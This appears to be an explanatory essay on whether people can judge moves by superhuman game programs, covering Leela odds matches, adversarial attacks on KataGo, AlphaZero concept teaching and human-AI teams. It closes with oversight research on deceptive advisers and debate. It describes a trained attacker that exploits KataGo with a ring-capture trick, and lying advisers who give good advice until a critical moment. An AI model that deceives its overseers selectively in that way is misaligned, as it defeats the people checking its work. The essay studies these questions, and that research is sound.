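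### Matches against grandmasters

Early versions of these programs were much weaker. One version starts the game without its queen, against an opponent who starts without a knight. When volunteers launched it, they estimated its strength in rapid games at about 2250 on Lichess's scale, according to *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By March 2026 Kaufman, who now helps run the programs, estimated its strength in blitz at about 2800. The time limits differ, so not all of the increase is improvement.

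Grandmasters have played several matches in which Leela started without a knight or rook. In the table, "15 min + 10 s" means the player starts with 15 minutes and gains ten seconds with each move.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9½–4½ |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
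| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3½–4½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |

Leela did not yet have a network trained for odds games when it played Navara. Leela's match with Lenderman was unofficial, but Marcogio9 contrasts the score with Komodo Dragon's only three wins in 21 games against grandmasters, the best earlier result by an engine at knight odds and that time limit. Kaufman says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose at rook odds.

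Benjamin was 60 and had a rating of 2473, down from a peak of 2620. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, he won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked in symmetrical structures, which have long troubled engines. In the fourth game he had a winning position but settled for a draw by repeating moves. He miscalculated in the fifth, losing a piece and the game, then played safely for three draws to win the match.

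### Slow games without a rook

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela on Lichess. They played 38 games, and Leela started 31 of them without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. Leela won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5.

The players in these games had an average rating of 2166, and the strongest was an international master rated 2463. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* calculates from the score that Leela performed like a player rated 2321. This may underestimate Leela's strength, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

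The report's author ran the programs on his own home computers, so he had a stake in the result. But the players met in person, which made cheating much harder than online, and wins and draws earned cash prizes. The report also links to the rook-odds games, so others can check them.

The five people who beat Leela simplified the game and reached a winning ending. When Leela won, its opponents had seldom made an obvious blunder. They had usually overlooked something in a complicated position, because of the complexity or because they were short of time. The author thinks players of master strength can usually find such tactics if they have enough time.

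Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it with Stockfish 17.1. Some players lost with 90–92%, and some drew with up to 94%. The winners' scores are high partly because of how Lichess calculates accuracy, so they don't prove that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. Lichess scores a move by how much it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning. A player with an extra rook starts with a very high chance, and if he keeps it, he will get a high score even if many of his moves were not the best. The lower scores show that a few mistakes were enough to waste a large advantage.

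Extra time also seems to help people a lot. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. The comparison is rough because the opponents were so different. Leela also tends to get better performance ratings against stronger players, because it often allows an early draw by repetition and weaker players are more likely to accept one. From the Jerusalem results, the author estimates that a fair opponent in slow chess would be rated about 2400 if Leela plays without a rook and about 2600 if it plays without a knight.

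### A queen for a knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating over 2500 who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by Kaufman, reports that Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong players when they had three minutes for the whole game. He then gave them an extra second per move.

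Grandmasters, international masters and one lower-titled player with a similar online rating played more than 400 games at the longer time limit. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20–14, after a losing score on his first day. The international master Felix Xie had the next best score, 25–32, and nobody else scored much above 30%.

Xiong's result does not clearly show that he is stronger than Leela at these odds. If he and Leela were equal and drew no games, he would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five. He had also practised against Leela at full queen odds in very fast games, which he said helped.

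The programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz games prove little because people make "dumb errors of blindness" when they have so little time. In the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), he asked for games of half an hour or an hour per player. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play that long for a small prize, and that longer games make undetectable cheating easier. Kaufman agreed that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred points in longer games. He added that people usually have to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose at full queen odds.

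Whittington also wanted to see games in which Leela had won without simple tactics. Kaufman had not sorted the games and referred him to videos, most of them about smaller handicaps. Kaufman chooses the networks, adjusts the settings and provides the computers for these programs, so it would be useful for someone outside the project to count the blunders.

A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with Leela playing without either knight and each player again getting three minutes. To succeed, a challenger had to win at least ten games and win more than they lost. Kaufman expected this would probably take another grandmaster of Xiong's class.

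### Who plays the machines online

By December 2025 people had played more than a million games against the Leela odds programs, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for larger handicaps, and its author suspects they overstate Leela's strength. People who keep winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela moves quickly, and many opponents play just as fast. They may also resign early because the games are unrated and they can easily start another.

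One person can also distort a group's average. The author traced a spike in the results for opponents rated between 1400 and 1499 to one user who had played more than a thousand games.

Selection can also favour people. One commenter lost his first couple of games against Leela at queen odds, then kept playing until he had won more than half of some 70 games. Stopping then guaranteed him a winning score, although he probably also improved. Another commenter, who had played only about 15 normal games of chess in his life, beat Leela within nine or ten attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. He exchanged pieces until he could examine every threat it had left.

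### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

Stockfish has misjudged other blocked positions besides Leela's fortress, and some are simple enough for a beginner to read. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to get through. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can keep moving his king. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw, after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela does no better on such positions.

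The same problem came up in a puzzle that the author and a friend spent hours on. They concluded that a line ten moves deep led to a draw because the extra pawns were useless. The engine marked their answer wrong, but its line also ended in a draw when they played it through.

One commenter points out that every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of games against itself. Blocked positions are so rare that code for recognising them has not improved results enough to justify the added complexity. He thinks a slightly weaker version that does recognise them would be fairly easy to make. Selecting programs by their results can therefore leave errors that almost never lose a game, and a human judge may be able to catch some of them.

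### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang and colleagues found a more serious weakness in KataGo. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The attacking program could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained another attacker, which won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo examined about 4,000 continuations per move, enough to play much better than any person. With ten million continuations per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games (72%).

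The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the stones. The attacker otherwise plays terribly and loses to amateurs, so beating KataGo, which beats professionals, does not make it better than professionals.

People can learn this trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then beat a leading KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other top programs.

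But it took a machine to find the weakness. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Once people had seen the attack, they could understand it, copy it and explain it to others.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. With a modest amount of search, the updated KataGo won all 50 games against the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo.

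Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

- **More training positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding examples of attacks. A new attacker beat the version from May 2024 in 56% of games.
- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other nine times. The final attacker won 42% of games.
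- **A different network.** KataGo's usual network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this was the problem. The researchers trained a new program with a network that can relate distant points directly. An attacker beat it in 78% of games.

In these games the defending programs examined about 65,000 continuations per move. Training a program against any one fixed attack took little compute, but new attackers found others, mostly variants of the same ring trick. The new attacks looked only subtly different to people and were no harder for a person to defend against. A human expert could also carry out several of them.

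### Losing a game and misjudging a move

Game results leave little doubt that people lose to the best machines, and that they make serious mistakes under pressure even with a large head start. The results are much weaker evidence about whether people can judge a single move, because even rare mistakes add up over a game. In the queen-for-knight challenge, beating Leela generally took more than 70 moves. A player with a 2% chance of making a serious mistake on each move would have only about a 24% chance of playing 70 moves without one.

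A player can also judge a move correctly and still lose the game. When Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, its opponent may see at once that the retreat is a poor move. He still has to play well afterwards, perhaps with only seconds left. If he makes a mistake and loses, the score doesn't show that he judged the retreat correctly.

No one asked the players in Jerusalem to rate Leela's moves during the games, either. If the author is right that masters can usually find the tactics with enough time, some of the players who lost might have judged the decisive positions correctly without a time limit. A researcher could test this by stopping a game before the mistake, showing the player Leela's last move and asking who is winning.

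## How experts have judged machine moves

During the famous matches between people and machines, players and commentators often said what they thought of a machine's move before they knew how the game would end, though nobody stopped play to ask for their judgments. Many of these remarks survive only second-hand, and people remember them mainly because someone turned out to be wrong. Later studies are more systematic, but most measure what people learned from machines, not how well they judged particular moves.

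### A bug that looked like depth

Deep Blue lost the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov. Near the end, the computer had two rooks against his rook and bishop, but two of his pawns stood side by side, two squares from promotion. The obvious move was to give check with a rook. Deep Blue instead moved that rook to the far end of the board, where it did little to stop the pawns, and its team resigned after Kasparov's next move.

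Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had produced the rook move. Kasparov did not know about the bug, and Silver argues that Kasparov decided "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd, 2015).

This conclusion would have been understandable. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes on the game, which show that the obvious check also loses. In one of Nunn's lines, Kasparov gives up his bishop, walks his king through a long series of checks and has a large advantage about 14 moves later. A machine that had calculated all this would have had no reason to prefer the check. Anyone who believed that Deep Blue looked that far ahead could therefore find a deep reason for its move, even though there was none.

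The story is popular but uncertain. It is Silver's account of Kasparov's thoughts, and Boyd accepts that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play. Finley wrote in Wired in 2012 that the puzzling move comes at the end of game 1 or the beginning of game 2, depending on who is telling the story. He also quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who called it "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Seirawan can't have been describing the rook move, because Deep Blue was losing when it played that. His words fit a move from game 2, so some versions of the story have probably merged a bad move in one game with a very good one in the next.

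### Resigning a level position

In game 2, Deep Blue had the better position and could have won two pawns by advancing its queen. Nunn noted that most programs of the time would have taken the pawns, and that this would have given Kasparov considerable counterplay. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns, then put its bishop in front of the pawn Kasparov needed to push. Nunn called the exchange remarkable and wondered whether it came from very deep analysis or subtle programming.

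Kasparov suspected that a strong player had helped Deep Blue, but he never proved it. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess, argues that the suspicion was plausible at the time, because programs calculated well but tended to grab material and were poor at long-term planning. Kasparov correctly judged the moves to be very strong. If Deep Blue did find them alone, he underestimated what a machine could do.

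A few moves later Deep Blue made a real error by moving its king to the wrong square. Kasparov resigned one move after that. According to Nunn's analysis, Kasparov could have drawn by giving up his bishop and then checking the white king repeatedly. UALR Public Radio (2014) reports that his supporters worked this out the same night.

So Kasparov rated a level position as lost. The moves don't show why. He may have been tired, or assumed that a machine that had just played so well would not allow a draw. Judging a move by its player's record can lead to this kind of mistake.

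### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo's best-known move was move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players traditionally thought such a stone gave the opponent too much territory. One of the two commentators on the English broadcast said he had thought it was a mistake. The other, the professional Michael Redmond, called it very strange and said he didn't know whether it was good or bad. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied, and lost the game.

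*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move exceptionally strong and treats it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee as saying that AlphaGo's moves made him wonder whether the moves he had known were the right ones.

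Redmond's first reaction to the move was a good one, although the commentators' first reactions are often retold as a failure of human judgment. He could see that the move broke a rule of thumb but not what it achieved, so he suspended judgment. Suspending judgment would not be enough for someone who has to approve or reject a move.

AlphaGo made the opposite mistake in game 4. On move 78 Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong on its next move, but that its estimated chance of winning fell only around move 87. Until then the estimate had been about 70%. Lee won the game, his only win of the match, and said afterwards that the wedge was the only move he could see.

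Other professionals called the move divine. Later analysis suggested that the best reply would have defeated it, so experts may have overrated it because of what happened next. Fischhoff found this hindsight bias in students, and it affects almost every later account of these games.

Experts in these two matches both overrated and underrated the machines' moves. Kasparov reportedly saw depth in a move that came from a bug, while commentators who knew how people normally play Go at first missed the strength of move 37. A judge's existing beliefs about the machine seem to matter a great deal. Kasparov knew that Deep Blue could search far more positions than he could, whereas most professionals had expected Lee to win easily before the match in Seoul.

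### A grandmaster against perfect play

Experts and engines can both misjudge a famous move, and it is often unclear which is right. A tablebase settles the question for positions with few pieces. To build one, a computer lists every arrangement of the pieces and marks those in which one side is checkmated. It then works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds no more. The table gives the correct result of every position and a best move for each side.

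In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, made such a table for king and queen against king and rook. Chess books described this ending as a fairly routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time US champion, bet Thompson that he could win it while the table chose the moves for the rook's side.

The game started from a position that the queen's side could win in 31 moves. The fifty-move rule gave Browne 50 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate, 19 more than perfect play required, but he still ran out. The table defended in a way the books did not teach. It often moved the rook far from its king, where people expected the queen to attack both at once and win the rook. In many of these positions no such attack existed.

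Browne studied the ending and tried again from another position that needed 31 moves. This time he captured the rook on his 50th move, the last one the rule allowed.

Browne was right throughout both games that his position was winning, so he could rate it without being able to play it. He improved quickly once he knew what he had misunderstood, though after this study he still needed 19 moves more than perfect play. The books' mistake was therefore too serious for a five-minute lesson to fix, but the ending was not so hard that months of work would have made no difference to him. This evidence comes from only one player and two games.

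### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, took a strong interest in endings like this. He argued that people can follow a machine's play only if it falls within what he called the human window. A tablebase is outside the window because it has too many entries to memorise, even though using it takes almost no calculation. An engine that relies on brute search is also outside it, because nobody can repeat its calculation, though its rules for evaluating a position may fit on a few pages.

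People can only use a method that is small enough to remember and short enough to carry out. One example is "Drive the king to the edge, then look for a check that also attacks the rook", although it will sometimes waste moves. Michie worried about the same problem in machines that help run power stations or control air traffic, where operators may need to know quickly whether a strange recommendation makes sense.

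A recent study tries to put a number on how hard a line of chess is to follow. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, starts from the gap Δ between an engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. The bigger the gap, the easier it should be to find the best move. He assumes that a player finds it with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is smaller for stronger players. He sets it at 10 hundredths of a pawn for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. The difficulty of a line, which he calls its entropy, is then

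S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ),

with one probability for each ply. It measures in bits how much a player has to sort out to see the whole line.

Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the next at each of eight ply. An expert would find each best move 99.3% of the time and the whole line 95% of the time, so the line's entropy is less than a tenth of a bit. A beginner would find each move 62% of the time and the whole line about 2% of the time, so the entropy is about 5.5 bits.

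Barthelemy takes four bits of entropy, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as roughly what people can manage over eight ply. He applied the formula to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Chess Championship. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between six and seven bits throughout the game. For experts, it was often below four, but they too had trouble when the engine rated the position nearly level. About 64% of the positions were within one pawn of level. He concludes that an engine's evaluation often has little practical value for most players, because they could not find the moves it depends on.

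No beginner or expert took part, however. The differences between the two groups follow from the values Barthelemy chose for Δ₀, though he based these on earlier data about players' choices. His formula also treats a choice between two equally good moves as maximally hard, adding a full bit, even though a player can pick either move and lose nothing. This may explain some of the difficulty he finds in level positions, which often offer several good moves.

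Even so, his basic point is sound. Two positions can both have a score of +1 even though one wins through obvious captures and the other only through eight precise moves. An adviser who gave the entropy as well as the score would help a player judge whether he could play the line correctly. The man in Hart's story who played the AI's winning move and then lost would have known how hard the line was to play.

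### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People could judge more machine moves if they could learn the ideas behind them. Schut and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's neural network and teach them to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its network represents it internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared a line that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had examined and rejected. They looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the positions in the preferred line a higher total than the corresponding positions in the rejected ones. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the two lines at step t, the problem is to

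make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, while v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Keeping the sum small makes most of the weights zero, so only a few features count. Schut and colleagues call such a set of weights a concept. When a concept describes something that AlphaZero's plan avoids, they reverse the inequality.

Most sets of weights found this way would be useless for teaching, so the researchers showed another AI system positions where each concept applied and kept only the concepts that helped it improve. They also wanted ideas that were new to people, so they kept only concepts containing information found in AlphaZero's own games but not in human ones. Finally, they searched for positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles.

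The concepts come without names or explanations. In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first rank and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but by AlphaZero's evaluation it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

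Four of the world's best grandmasters, including past or present world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, then solved new ones based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, give these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
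|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with the first three players each attempting 12 puzzles before and 12 after, and the fourth attempting 16 each time. If so, they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before, respectively.

All four grandmasters improved, but there was no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have improved simply by getting used to the task. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could score higher by noticing that the answer was usually a surprising quiet move, without learning why it was good. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, but Rozenblit and Keil showed that feeling one understands something is weak evidence that one does. Schut and colleagues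 describe the result as a small-scale proof of concept.

A version with two groups would be more convincing. Both would solve the same puzzles, but between rounds one group would study examples of the concepts and the other would study strong AlphaZero moves unrelated to those concepts.

Before the teaching, one of the strongest players in the world predicted none of AlphaZero's moves, and the highest scorer of the four predicted 38%. The researchers had selected positions in which AlphaZero's ideas differed from human ones, so these scores show how badly experts can do on a machine's most unfamiliar moves and probably understate how well they do on ordinary ones.

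*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from deeper layers, which are closer to its choice of move. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas in a form that the researchers' method could not detect.

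### What Go players learned

AlphaGo's effect on professional players is easier to measure because records of their games exist from long before and after its match with Lee. Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, counting only the first 60 moves of each game.

Researchers used the Go program KataGo to score human players' moves. In every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The researchers subtracted the difference, in percentage points, from 100. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. The average score changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs.

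Players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game. A game's novel move is the first to produce a sequence not seen in any previous game. Before 2016, these moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

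- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. The researchers removed these and found that the rest had improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no one had played before. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players also improved on moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendation, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

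The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to their records, treating those moves as if they had been played before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so players were not just copying new openings from the programs.

This is good evidence that players learned something more general than lists of moves. But the study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open how much of the improvement AI caused. The study also measures improvement using KataGo, which is the kind of program that players learned from. If KataGo wrongly favors some moves and players adopt them, their scores will rise. This probably explains little of the improvement, since KataGo beats everyone who plays it normally, but the ring attack shows that its evaluations can be wrong.

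Chess players improved more gradually than Go players. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, studied more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. One likely reason for the difference is that chess programs grew stronger over decades, so players could learn from them along the way, while Go programs went from weaker than professionals to clearly stronger in a couple of years.

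Elite chess players have recently become slightly less precise, according to Anicker's summary of the same study. He suggests they deliberately play inferior moves to avoid openings their opponents have prepared with an engine. If so, agreement with an engine is an imperfect measure of a player's judgment, because the player may know the engine's move and have a good reason not to play it.

### "The engine says"

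Anicker studied how people's comments about machine moves changed over time. He collected about 271 hours of commentary, or 2.2 million words, on 11 top tournaments between 2013 and 2024. He searched the transcripts for words such as "engine" and "human", then read the important passages closely.

At the 2013 world championship, the commentators worked without an engine, saying they wanted to give a human view. This was awkward because any viewer with a computer could see when they were wrong. From 2014, broadcasters usually displayed a bar beside the board that showed how strongly an engine's evaluation favored one side, but not which move the engine recommended.

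Anicker reports that commentators now usually start from the engine's evaluation bar, and immediately withdraw or soften their opinion if it doesn't match the bar. When they want to praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they tend to call it good "practically speaking", a phrase that appears 24 times in his transcripts. They most often report an evaluation as something the engine or computer "says", a wording that appears 158 times.

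These counts show how commentators talk, but not how often they would have been wrong without the bar or how often they changed a correct opinion because of it. To find out, a researcher could ask them to write down who is winning before the bar appears, then compare their answers with deeper engine analysis.

The bar also helps with only one part of judging a move, which is rating it. A commentator who sees the bar swing towards White knows that Black has probably made a mistake, but may not know what the mistake was or how White should exploit it. His rating is now nearly as good as the engine's, but he may be no better than before at predicting the next move or checking the reason given for a move.

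Professional chess players run into this problem in their own preparation. They memorise long opening lines from engines, and when an opponent plays something unexpected, they sometimes make mistakes soon afterwards because they never understood the moves they had learned. One commentator at the 2024 world championship said that the trouble with the computer as an assistant is that it is "far, far too strong for you". The Go data are more hopeful, since professionals' replies to unexpected moves got better after 2016. Players may understand more than they used to, though still much less than they have memorised.

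Unexpected moves therefore offer a practical way to test whether a player understands an engine's move or is only relying on its score. A player who understands the move should be able to say, without consulting the engine again, what would change if a pawn stood on a different square, or how to punish a weak reply.

Chess commentators have mostly done well to rely on the engine's score, but nobody had designed these engines to mislead the people who relied on them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo were built to win games, and nothing in their design rewarded them for making a bad move look good to a commentator. The networks trained to play with pieces missing come closer to deception because they learn which positions lead people into error, but they don't give their opponents false advice. A commentator who withdraws his opinion whenever the evaluation bar disagrees would do the same if someone had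 altered the bar. Researchers have since tested players with chess advisers told to mislead them.

### Teams of people and machines

In 1998, after his loss to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player could consult an engine. The hope was that people would supply the long-term plans and engines would check the calculations. In freestyle chess, which came later, teams could use any mix of people and programs. Two American amateurs using three computers won a freestyle event in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines could make up for weaker chess skills.

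A team can do better than its human member without doing better than its machine. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate the two with a pair of formulas. If P(H), P(A) and P(H+A) are the results of the human, the AI and the team, then

gain to the human = P(H+A) − P(H)

gain from teamwork = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

For example, a player who scores 20% against an opponent alone and 80% with an engine has gained 60 points. If the engine scores 90% without him, the pair does 10 points worse than the engine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered many kinds of task. On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the teams did no better than their stronger member did alone.

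In chess, the value of the human partner has fallen as engines have improved. Anicker quotes a former world championship challenger who said in 2024 that ten years earlier, with his own knowledge and an ordinary laptop, he would not have feared a supercomputer. By 2024 he was no longer sure he would add anything even to a supercomputer. The German grandmaster Vincent Keymer says that people can no longer correct engines at all. Ciancarini and Pareschi, citing a 2023 study by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, note that people can contribute in a different way. In tournaments that allow engines, chess skill becomes a poorer guide to who will do well, while skill at choosing and adjusting the programs becomes more important.

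A made-up example shows why overriding a strong engine tends to backfire. Suppose an engine chooses a good move in 99% of positions. Its human partner corrects half of its mistakes but also replaces 2% of its good moves with bad ones. Over 10,000 positions, he corrects 50 mistakes and adds 198, so the team makes 248 mistakes, compared with 100 for the engine alone. To break even, he could spoil no more than about one good move in 200. The problem gets worse as the engine improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more good moves to spoil.

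People may also misjudge a machine partner that is not superior. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Kevin Yang, a student and chess master, tested eight players aged 18 to 29 in a variant called hand and brain. The "brain" names a type of piece, and the "hand" decides which move to make with it. On each turn, the player chose one role and an AI partner took the other. The partner was Maia, a program trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. Maia played at a rating of 1500, but Yang did not tell the players this. Their own online ratings ranged from 400 to 2200.

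The players generally reported little trust in Maia, though those who won trusted it more than those who didn't. Players switched roles more often in complex positions. Some took Maia's unexpected moves as signs of superior insight, while others were annoyed when it spoiled their plans or moved pieces back and forth for no reason. Yang acknowledges that the results are only suggestive, since the study had just eight players. Those who saw superior insight made the same inference that Kasparov reportedly made in 1997, but about a partner that an average club player could match.

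Human overrides can still help when people know an engine's particular weakness. Keymer's claim is too strong for blocked positions like Leela's fortress, which a person may judge better than Stockfish does. In Go, a human partner who knew about the ring attack could have stepped in before KataGo detected the danger. That partner would have had to leave KataGo's other moves alone, and would have learned about the weakness from another machine.

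## Experiments in which people supervise stronger systems

### A weak engine that ranked world champions

In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, used the chess engine Crafty to compare world champions from different eras. Crafty searched each position to a fixed depth, and Guid and Bratko averaged how much worse it rated each champion's moves than its own choices. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, had the smallest average difference.

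Critics pointed out that Crafty was weaker than many of the champions. Whenever a champion saw further than Crafty, his good move could count as a mistake. Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez replied in a 2008 paper that a deeper search or a stronger program would probably not reverse the order of two champions whose scores clearly differed.

An invented example shows why. Suppose every position offers two sensible moves. Player A picks the better one 90% of the time, player B 80% of the time, and the engine only 70% of the time. The engine's choice will match A's on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of moves and B's on 62%. It underrates both players but still ranks A higher. Because the difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, telling the players apart with reasonable confidence takes about 1,150 moves by each, compared with about 100 for a perfect judge.

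This assumes that the engine's mistakes don't depend on who is playing. If those mistakes happened to favor B's style, analyzing more moves would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Guid and Bratko also had to adjust for the difficulty of positions, because Capablanca tended to play simple ones, where anyone makes fewer mistakes.

A supervisor could use this method to decide which of two AI systems is better at a task, but not to stop an individual disastrous move, because the engine in the example is wrong about three moves in ten.

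### Honest and dishonest advisers

In *Lying to Chess Players for Alignment* (2023), a LessWrong user called Zane proposed a game that tests whether a weak player can notice a trap. The weak player faces an opponent who would normally beat him, but he can consult several much stronger players. Only one of them wants him to win, and he doesn't know which one, while the others try to make him lose. Yudkowsky had suggested the experiment as a way to find out whether people could get useful help with AI safety research from AI systems they couldn't trust.

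In "deception chess", the lying advisers have an easier job than the honest one, because they can recommend good moves for most of the game and lie only when it matters. If a game has ten critical moments and the player has a 95% chance of following the honest adviser at each, he has only about a 60% chance of getting through the game without falling for a lie. Volunteers have played just a few of these games, with people as the advisers, so nobody knows the real percentage.

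### Debates about a story the judge can't see

Larger experiments have tested the debate procedure. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. They typically make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be correct 50% of the time.

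Many of these trials use reading comprehension. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, the questions are about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters have read the story, but the judge hasn't. Debaters can show the judge certified quotations, so he knows at least those words are in the story.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a story write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Readers who saw both arguments chose no more accurately than readers who saw neither, and adding a round of rebuttals didn't help. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer that may be wrong.

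Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see all the material the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

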